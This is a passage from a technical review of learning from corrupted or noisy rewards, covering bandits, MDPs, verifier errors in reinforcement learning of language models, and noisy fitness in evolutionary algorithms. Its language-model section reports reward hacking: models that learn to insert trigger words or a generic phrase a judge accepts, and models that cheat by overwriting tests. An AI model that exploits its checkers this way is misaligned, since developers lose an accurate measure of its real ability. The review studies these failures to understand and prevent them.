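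This left open whether the factor K was necessary in general, although it was for BARBAR. If the best action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, an adversary can set the best action's reward to 0 throughout an epoch of about C rounds. All K actions then look equally good, so the algorithm tries each about C times in the next epoch, which makes that epoch K times as long as it should be.

In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) fix the epoch lengths in advance and give the spare rounds to the action that looked best in the previous epoch, which removes the factor K. They present it as the answer to the open question, but they also credit a 2021 method by Zimmert and Seldin with a regret of order C + Σ (log T)/Δ. Unlike theirs, that method has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy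 Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also reaches order log T + C with a simpler update. These results close the gap, apart from logarithmic factors.

The values in the last column below leave out constants and logarithms. They are for ten actions, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, with C = 1,000.

| Method | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | KC Σ 1/Δ | 900,000 |
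| Gupta and colleagues | KC + Σ 1/Δ | 10,090 |
| Hu and Chen | C + Σ 1/Δ | 1,090 |
| Lower bound | C | 1,000 |

### An adversary who sees the choice

These algorithms all rely on the adversary acting before the agent randomly chooses an action. A strong adversary acts after the choice, so it can use its whole budget on rounds where the agent happens to try a rare action. Many algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of choosing the action to keep their estimates unbiased. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, one unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 1,000.

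Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, solve this problem for linear bandits, where each action has d numerical features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Their estimator directly limits the effect of each reading, regardless of the action's probability. The regret is of order d√T + dC even if the true rewards also change from round to round, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, the agent must know C, and the method takes too much computation to be practical with a continuous range of actions.

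Against a strong adversary, any algorithm that doesn't know C must trade off tolerance to corruption against learning speed on clean rewards. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm's regret on clean rewards is at most R, corruption of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm with the best possible clean regret, d√T, can therefore tolerate corruption only up to about √T, or 1,000 units in a million rounds.

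### Corruption in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the adversary may alter both rewards and transitions in each episode. Altering a transition changes the future rewards the agent expects, so Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the change in the sum of the reward and the expected value of the next state. An episode's corruption is proportional to the largest such change over all state-action pairs, including those the agent never visits.

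Their algorithm has regret of order √T + C over T episodes, ignoring its dependence on the size of the MDP, and it does not need to know C. It runs several copies of a learning method, each with a different guess of C, and picks one at random in each episode. The limit that He and colleagues proved does not apply here because the adversary has to act before the agent chooses its policy. If the best policy is better than the second best by Δ, 1/Δ replaces √T in the bound whenever 1/Δ is smaller.

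*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) calculates regret from the observed rewards, so an agent gets credit for false rewards. When only the rewards are corrupt, its regret bound is of order U + √(UC), where U grows only with log² T. With U = 100 and C = 10,000, this is 1,100, well below C. Regret in true reward can be larger by an amount of order C, so the result does not contradict the lower bound.

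### Weighting data by uncertainty

With very many states, an agent can't average the readings for each one separately. It fits a function that predicts rewards from features of the state and action. A false reading does the most damage where the agent has little other data, because few other readings pull the fit back. He and colleagues therefore give each reading a weight

w = min(1, α/u)

where u is the agent's uncertainty about the chosen action before the reading and α is a threshold. In a simple case, the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + W), where W is the total weight of earlier readings of that action. With α = 0.1, the first reading has a weight of 0.1, and the weight rises to 1 after about 180 readings. The early attack on the ads would have much less effect on such an agent.

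The weights limit the total effect of corruption. An error c adds at most w·u·|c| to the error of the fit. Since w·u is never more than α, all the errors together add at most αC. For d features, the ordinary margin is of order √d, so choosing α = √d/C keeps the effect of corruption at the same order.

The regret is at most about the margin times the sum of the agent's uncertainties over all rounds. Readings with full weight contribute √d · √(dT) = d√T, as they would without corruption. For the others, w = α/u, so u = wu²/α. The sum of wu² is at most about d, up to a logarithm, so their uncertainties add up to d/α. They contribute √d · d/α = dC, and the total is

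d√T + dC

Without the weights, the margin has to widen by C, and the known bound includes a term of order dC√T. Ignoring d and constants, that term is 100,000 when T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, while the whole weighted bound is 1,100.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to nonlinear functions and to MDPs. It measures uncertainty by how much the functions that fit the past data differ in their predictions for the new state and action. The agent seeks out uncertain actions because they might turn out well, but gives less weight to what it observes after taking them. The regret is again of order √T + C, with factors that depend on the length of an episode and the complexity of the functions. Like the method of He and colleagues, this one requires a good upper estimate of C.

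### Human feedback and fixed datasets

When people compare pairs of outcomes instead of scoring them, the natural budget is the number of wrong answers. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows at most C flipped answers over T episodes, with one comparison in each. Its agent is designed to do well in the worst share p of episodes rather than on average. With uncertainty weighting and known transitions, the main terms of its regret are of order √(T/p) + C/p, omitting factors for the features and for how people's choices depend on reward. Focusing on the worst tenth of episodes instead of the average therefore multiplies the T term by about 3 and the C term by 10.

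An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect more readings to outweigh the false ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the data. Part of the resulting error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the part that depends on ε remains. If ε stays fixed, the total corruption budget grows in proportion to the dataset.

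### Temporary and persistent errors

The same thing happens in a CRMDP, the model in which a corrupt state returns the same wrong reward on every visit. If one state always overstates its reward by 0.5, the largest error at every step is 0.5. Over T steps the budget is

C = 0.5 + 0.5 + … = 0.5T

and a regret bound proportional to C allows a loss of 0.5 per step forever.

Even an agent that is completely fooled by the error satisfies this bound. Suppose the shower has a true reward of 0.4 and an observed reward of 0.9, while the best accurate room is worth 0.8. An agent that stays in the shower loses 0.4 a step, which is less than 0.5. In general, the corrupt state can look best only if its true reward is within 0.5 of the best, so an agent that trusts the sensor never loses more than 0.5 a step here. The agent still satisfies the bound if we count only the errors it receives, because each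 step in the shower adds 0.5 to the budget and only 0.4 to the regret.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) makes the same criticism of budget models, whose bounds become linear if a single state is fully adversarial in every episode. It instead assumes that transitions can change arbitrarily at a few fixed steps of each episode. The regret then grows as √T, however large the changes, but exponentially with the number of such steps. This solves the problem for transitions but not for false rewards, because regret is calculated from the rewards that the agent observes.

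A budget does describe a persistent fault that someone eventually repairs. If an engineer fixes the shower sensor after 2,000 steps, C stays at 1,000 however long the robot runs. Over a million steps, a bound of order C then allows an average loss of about 0.001 per step. The CRMDP can't represent this case because its corruption function never changes. A brief power surge that disturbs every sensor in the house also uses little of a budget, but a limit on the number of corrupt states doesn't cover it.

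The budget model fits temporary corruption, such as a click-fraud campaign that stops or a burst of fake restaurant reviews. Lykouris and colleagues also mention building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. If bots instead interfere with a steady share η of the clicks, the budget grows like ηT and the bound becomes linear in T. That bound can be too pessimistic, because such interference changes each ad's average by at most η, so the best ad still looks best if it leads by more than 2η.

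The boat race and the string-comparison checker fit the CRMDP because their errors recur until a developer changes the scoring rule.

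## What verifier errors do to language models in training

A checker that compares strings makes the same mistakes throughout training. The harm depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. If it can't, the errors usually slow its learning. If it can, its accuracy may stop improving or fall almost to zero while its reward keeps rising.

### From scores to updates

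Most of the experiments use GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimisation, or a close variant. The model writes a group of G answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the verifier scores each one as 0 or 1. An answer's advantage, Aᵢ, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. At each step, the training program changes the model's parameters by

η(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

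where η is the step size and ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ to question x more likely.

If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The training step then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. GRPO compares each answer with its group instead of training a second network to predict how well the model will do, as the older method PPO does.

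Developers usually add clipping, which removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than about 20 percent from what it was when the model wrote the answers. Many also add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues work out what these updates do when the verifier errs at random. Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. Right answers earn 1 − ρ− on average and wrong ones ρ+, so the average score is

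q = (1 − p)(1 − ρ−) + pρ+ = 1 − ρ− − Jp

A score of 0 or 1 with mean q has standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages are therefore

right answer: (1 − ρ− − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong answer: (ρ+ − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

and they differ by J/σ.

To see how this moves the model, suppose that a single parameter z controls the share of wrong answers, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. Weighting each kind of answer by its probability, the expected change in z per step is η times

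p(1 − p)(−J(1 − p)/σ) + (1 − p)(−p)(Jp/σ) = −p(1 − p)J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The share of wrong answers therefore follows

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, because wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones. If J is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and p only drifts at random because each group is a finite sample.

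Under the equation, a model also can't learn from a question it never answers correctly. At p = 1, nothing changes, regardless of verifier errors. With an accurate verifier, learning is fastest when the model is right half the time, about 12 times as fast as when it is right 95 percent of the time. The full version of the equation, which allows several kinds of right and wrong answer, has an extra positive factor that affects the speed of change but not its direction. In this version, the most common kind of right answer gradually replaces the other right answers.

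### Tests on programming problems

To test the equation, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some verdicts of an otherwise accurate checker. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, where the untrained model scored about 12.8 percent.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
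|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The signs agree with the equation, but the fall in the last row is much steeper than the equation predicts. For a question the model answers correctly 12.8 percent of the time, J/σ is −0.2 in that setting and 3.0 with an accurate checker, so the decline should have started at about 7 percent of the speed of the first row's improvement. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers. The software scores any answer over the length limit as 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

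At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The paper links this to its predictions for late training, but those predictions imply that false negatives do more harm, because p eventually shrinks like 1/t² without them and only like 1/t with them. The division by σ is a better explanation. At the untrained model's accuracy, the checker with ρ+ = 0.7 accepts 74 percent of answers, which gives σ = 0.44. The checker with ρ− = 0.7 accepts only 4 percent, which gives σ = 0.19. The equation therefore predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast with the second checker. If the model is right more than half the time, the equation predicts faster learning with the first. The finding may therefore hold only for questions that are hard for the model.

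### When noise also lowers the final accuracy

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", meaning the accuracy the model eventually reaches. The equation supports this, but the experiment could not confirm it because all the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. The researchers take no position on where the curves would end. A project with a fixed training budget would still get a worse model from noisy rewards, because the model would learn less before training stopped.

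A KL penalty changes the end point itself. It pulls p back towards its starting value p₀, and training settles where the pull balances the reward:

β [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = −η (J/σ) p(1 − p)

Suppose half of the model's answers are wrong at the start and η/β is 10. Training settles at 7 percent wrong answers with an accurate verifier, but at 21 percent when ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.5, and further training does not lower that figure. El Mansouri and colleagues tested five pairs of random error rates, from 0.05 and 0.15 up to 0.4 and 0.5, using a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes. The losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

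### How much random error models tolerate

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate verifier errors comes from mathematics. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using PPO and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. With 50 percent reversed, J is 0 and the model learned nothing, as the equation predicts.

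Plesner and colleagues studied a similar kind of error in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each answer with the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they had a fixed probability of reversing all the test results for the whole group of 16 answers. The table gives the average score on 90 other problems late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

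| Groups reversed | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The intervals are wide enough that 20 percent noise could lower the score by almost three points. Some of the gains may also come from formatting. An answer without a block of code received −0.25, and the researchers never reversed this penalty. Even at 50 percent noise, where the test results carry no information on average, the model's best score was 0.60, up from 0.49 before training.

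Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild error. It turns every advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f)A, which is 80 percent of its normal size at f = 0.1. Reversing answers independently at the same rate is more harmful. If the model is right 95 percent of the time and rewards are 0 or 1, independent reversals increase σ from 0.22 to 0.35, and the average advantage falls to half its normal size. They are especially harmful when all 16 answers in a group are right. Reversing the whole group would leave the scores equal and every advantage at zero, but a single reversed answer gets an advantage of almost −4, so the model learns to avoid a correct solution.

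The experiments fit this reasoning. Without errors, Qwen3's best score was 0.900. At an error rate of 10 percent, it was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed separate answers, and 0.854 when they reversed separate test results. The last two scores come from only two runs each. The study can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives, because swapping the false positive and false negative rates in its design barely changes the updates.

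Other model families seem less tolerant. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when rewards were reversed for 30 percent of questions, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Uncorrected noise in mathematics training also reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9 percent. However, noise may not be the only cause of such declines, since Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.658 to 0.505 during training with accurate rewards in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments.

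### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An exploitable error is a false positive that the model can learn to produce reliably. Egashira and colleagues compared such errors with random ones by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers for 500 steps, adding one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2 percent.

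| Error in the checker | Qwen, accuracy | OLMo, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
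| Accepts any answer containing a programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

If a verifier systematically rejects correct answers because of their format, a model can change its format and then learn normally. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both improved after a delay.

The systematic false positives stopped progress. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and training no longer pushed the models to become more exact. The polite word had the same effect, because the models put it in front of their usual reasoning. The programming word led them to write something that looked like a program and then give an arbitrary number as its result.

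Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't predict this collapse. The checker never rejected a right answer, so ρ− was 0 and J = 1 − ρ+ could not be negative. According to the equation, accuracy could then stall but not fall. The equation fails here because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, whereas this checker always accepted one kind of wrong answer.

To predict which errors cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger, calculated with the perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions. The team then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

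| Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase at the start | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Rewarding phrases that accompany good reasoning led to a plateau. Rewarding a phrase that accompanies bad reasoning led to a collapse if the phrase was common and had no effect if it was rare. Crowding out, as described in the model of Rad and colleagues, may explain this difference. Correct answers and answers containing the phrase both earn the full reward, and the more common kind grows faster, so a rare phrase disappears before it can spread.

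Small changes to an error can alter the outcome. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, rather than both, it made fewer errors, but the models were less accurate after training. When the programming word worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word, so that error had no effect on it, but the same model collapsed at most tolerances when the checker accepted near misses. The main pattern held in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

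These errors are artificial, but similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to give the same generic opening phrase as its answer in 94 percent of cases because the judge accepted it. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model, the judge's scores rose during training while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison doesn't show which difference between the judges was responsible.

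### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the checker works but the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a published set of mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposed to be wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a first sample of 20, eight keys were correct. They rechecked the set with stronger models and by hand, removed 16.4 percent of it, and kept 12,769 problems.

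They trained the same Qwen model on what remained. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. The drop grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent. With all keys wrong and one attempt per problem, the model did better than before training, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training.

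Such keys are harmful because they can make J negative. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer, so ρ− is 1. It accepts the wrong answers that match the key, so J = −ρ+. If the key is the model's most common mistake, ρ+ is large and training strongly reinforces the mistake. Questions with correct keys have a J of 1, so an average J over all questions describes neither group.

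This also explains why noise correction failed. Cai and colleagues' corrections use the same error rates for every question, so they can't reverse the update on some questions and leave it alone on others. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections and four other algorithms with half of the keys wrong. All five performed about as well as ordinary GRPO, more than 3 points below training on correct keys.

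*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a wrong key can affect training only if the model can write a matching answer. A random number should then be a fairly harmless key, but Zhu and Kang found that random keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. Rare matches may be enough to cause this drop, since a single accepted answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of almost 4.

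Human errors in answer keys had a comparable effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 of them, or 62 percent, had wrong keys. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent compared with training on the corrected ones, depending on the model.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

False positives that occur naturally in programming tests did much less harm in Zhang's study of leaky tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, about half of these programs were wrong. The leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

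These errors are as persistent as those in the arithmetic experiments. The difference may be that each gap in the tests affects only one problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help the model with the next, whereas a phrase that the checker always accepts works on every problem. The gaps are also easy to find before training. Checking 16 programs per problem predicted where they would matter, and repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

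### The dispute over random rewards

If a reward is unrelated to the answer, J is 0 and the model should not improve. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), found that it sometimes does. According to Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

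Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. A random advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so its effects cancel as long as probabilities stay within the clipping limits. If an earlier update has pushed a word's probability above the upper limit, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the probability down. The upper limit is 1.2 times the word's starting probability, so a word that starts at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a word that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

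*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2026) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026), dispute the clipping account. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. They argue that the gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards helped both a Qwen and a Llama model on two kinds of task they could already do well, but helped neither on difficult logic problems. Contamination alone would not explain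 the gains for Llama.

The three explanations agree that random rewards bring out an ability the model already has. Egashira and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen model's arithmetic accuracy from 20.6 to 53.3 percent just by lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes the model's choice of words less random. OLMo's accuracy rose from 16.2 to 28.3 percent. Rewards for style can have an effect similar to that of random rewards. Lv and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model only for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking its answers, and its accuracy on mathematics exceeded 70 percent.

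The gain is also less general than the original result suggests. The programming test at J = 0 trained a Qwen model on random rewards, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards. Whatever the mechanism is, it depends on the model, task and training settings.

Shao and colleagues had also reported that training with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong gave almost the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training with correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that some were actually right. The result no longer held once these were removed. Researchers can guard against such mistakes by comparing against a run with random rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, used one to check that its 4.65-point gain on MATH-500 came from the new reward and not from training itself.

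### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The arithmetic experiments give the clearest support for this conclusion. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points when the checker made an error that at first affected very few answers. Accepting one-sided near misses also did more harm than accepting two-sided ones, although the checker made fewer errors in the one-sided case.

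But the error rate can also determine whether a model learns at all. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, the loss from reversed groups rose from 2 points at a 30 percent rate to more than 50 points at 50 percent. The programming word caused a collapse when it always worked and almost no harm when it worked half the time. The survey itself describes judges that pushed a model below its starting accuracy when they were right 81 percent of the time or less, and improved it when they were right at least 92 percent of the time. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random errors led to losses of up to 30.7 points, more than the 21 points Qwen lost because of the polite word, although the tasks and models differ.

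The conclusion therefore holds best for exploitable errors, whose rate before training predicts little because the model changes it during training. For random errors, the rate is still the best predictor of the outcome. Gupta and Joshi's more detailed claim, that the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome and their rate determines how much they hurt training, fits the evidence better. However, the result with the programming word shows that the rate can also change the kind of outcome.

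The main caveat is that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Relying on Qwen may make random errors look too harmless and exploitation look too common. In the arithmetic experiments, randomly rejecting half the right answers lowered Qwen's score by 1.5 points and OLMo's by 13.5. In another experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2 percent showed cheating, then used reinforcement learning with tests that the models could overwrite. Two models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

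## How evolutionary algorithms cope with noisy fitness

Evolutionary algorithms also learn from a score that may be wrong, but most of them use it only to choose between candidate solutions. Such an algorithm keeps a population of one or more candidates. In each generation, it creates new candidates by mutation (random changes to existing ones) and gives each a score, called its fitness. Selection then keeps the candidates with the best scores. An error does harm only if it changes which candidates survive. Most research on faulty fitness scores deals with noise rather than fixed corruption.

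### Noise models and test problems

*Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018) describes two main noise models. *Posterior noise* adds a random number to the candidate's score. *Prior noise* randomly changes a copy of the candidate and scores that copy accurately, leaving the stored candidate unchanged. One-bit prior noise flips one randomly chosen bit with probability p, while bitwise prior noise flips each bit independently with a small probability.

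Theorists mostly test algorithms on strings of n bits, where the best string is all ones. OneMax counts the ones in a string, and LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero. The string 11011 scores 4 on OneMax and 2 on LeadingOnes. Flipping one bit changes a OneMax score by 1, but it can cut a LeadingOnes score from n to 0.

The simplest algorithm, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps one parent candidate. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as well. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) notes that, without noise, standard evolutionary algorithms solve OneMax in order n log n evaluations. If i bits are wrong, a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else about once every en/i steps, and adding up these waiting times gives about en log n. LeadingOnes takes longer because, as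 *On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics* (2026) explains, only flipping the first zero can improve the score, while changes to later bits have no effect on it. Each improvement takes order n steps, so the total is order n².

Theorists consider an algorithm efficient if its expected running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The main question is how much noise an algorithm can tolerate before its expected running time becomes superpolynomial.

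### Resampling or a larger population

Suppose two OneMax candidates have 60 and 61 ones out of 100, and posterior noise has a standard deviation of 10. If each is evaluated once, the difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10√2, or about 14.1, so the better candidate scores higher only about 53 percent of the time. Resampling evaluates each candidate n times and averages the results, which divides the standard deviation by √n. With 200 evaluations of each candidate, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1, and the comparison is right 84 percent of the time. Reaching 98 percent takes 800 evaluations of each.

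A large population can get more information from the same number of evaluations. Suppose the algorithm instead scores 2,000 random strings once each. For any given position, about half of the strings have a 1, and their true scores are higher than the others' by 1 on average. A single score has a standard deviation of about 11.2, from the noise and the other 99 bits combined, so the difference between the two halves' average scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. The half with a 1 therefore has the higher average score 98 percent of the time for each position. The algorithm learns about all 100 bits with little more than the 1,600 evaluations that resampling needed for one. This works because each bit of a OneMax string adds to the score independently of the others.

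Evolutionary algorithms can reduce the effect of noise by resampling, which means scoring each candidate several times and averaging the results, or by using a large population. In *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, Rakshit, Konar and Das (2016) call these explicit and implicit averaging. Evolutionary search keeps returning to promising regions, so a large population contains many similar candidates whose errors partly cancel. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) showed that less accurate scores sometimes make a search more efficient, because the same budget covers more candidates. In simulations in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but slowed large ones much less, and the best population size grew with the noise.

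An algorithm that resamples must also decide how many readings to take of each candidate. A fixed number wastes readings on candidates that are easy to tell apart, so many methods start with a few and add more until the difference is clear. As a search approaches the best solution, the differences shrink and the number of readings usually has to grow. Cauwet (2014), in *Noisy Optimization*, proves that for continuous problems a fixed number is enough if the variance of the noise falls at least as fast as f^z for some z above 2, where f is the expected loss. This fits the earlier formula, 8σ²/Δ². If the differences Δ shrink in proportion to f and the variance in proportion to f^z, the number of readings needed varies as f^(z − 2), which does not grow as f falls when z is 2 or more.

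The theorem does not apply to Cauwet's example of shrinking noise, a control program that always succeeds at its best setting. The variance is zero at that setting, but the variance of a success-or-failure result shrinks only in proportion to the failure rate, so z is 1.

### How much noise a single candidate tolerates

The (1+1) algorithm copes badly with noise because most mutations near the best string make it worse. When one bit of a OneMax string is wrong, a mutation corrects it only about once in en steps, while mutations that damage a correct bit are common. The algorithm can therefore afford to mistake a slightly worse copy for a better one only about once in n comparisons. With bell-shaped posterior noise, the probability of this mistake is roughly e^(−1/(4σ²)), which equals 1/n when

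σ² = 1/(4 log n)

Roostapour and colleagues report that the running time is polynomial up to this variance and superpolynomial if the variance is larger by any constant factor above 1. For n = 100, the limit is a standard deviation of about 0.23, less than a quarter of what one bit adds to the score. For one-bit prior noise, the limit on p is of order (log n)/n.

LeadingOnes is much more sensitive to noise. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (Sudholt, 2018) studies the usual version of the algorithm, which scores the parent again in every comparison. Suppose the parent has 80 leading ones and a mutation flips bit 40 of the copy, whose true score is then 39. If noise flips bit 10 while the algorithm re-evaluates the parent, the parent scores 9 and the copy replaces it. At first, flipping bit 40 back would restore the score to 80, but until that happens, bits 41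 to 80 have no effect on the score, so further mutations gradually scramble them.

Sudholt proves that for noise rates p up to 1/2, the expected running time is of order

n² · exp(Θ(min{pn², n}))

where Θ stands for a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The upper bound for weak noise has a simple proof. Without noise, a run takes order n² steps. The probability of getting through that many steps without an error is about e^(−pn²), up to constants in the exponent, so the algorithm needs about e^(pn²) attempts. This assumes that each error sends the search back to the start, which for LeadingOnes is close to the truth. The running time stops being polynomial once p exceeds the order of (log n)/n², or about 1 in 2,000 for n = 100 if we ignore constants. In Sudholt's experiments with 100 bits, running times rose steeply around p = 1/256, and at p = 1/64 almost every run reached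 the limit of 100,000 generations.

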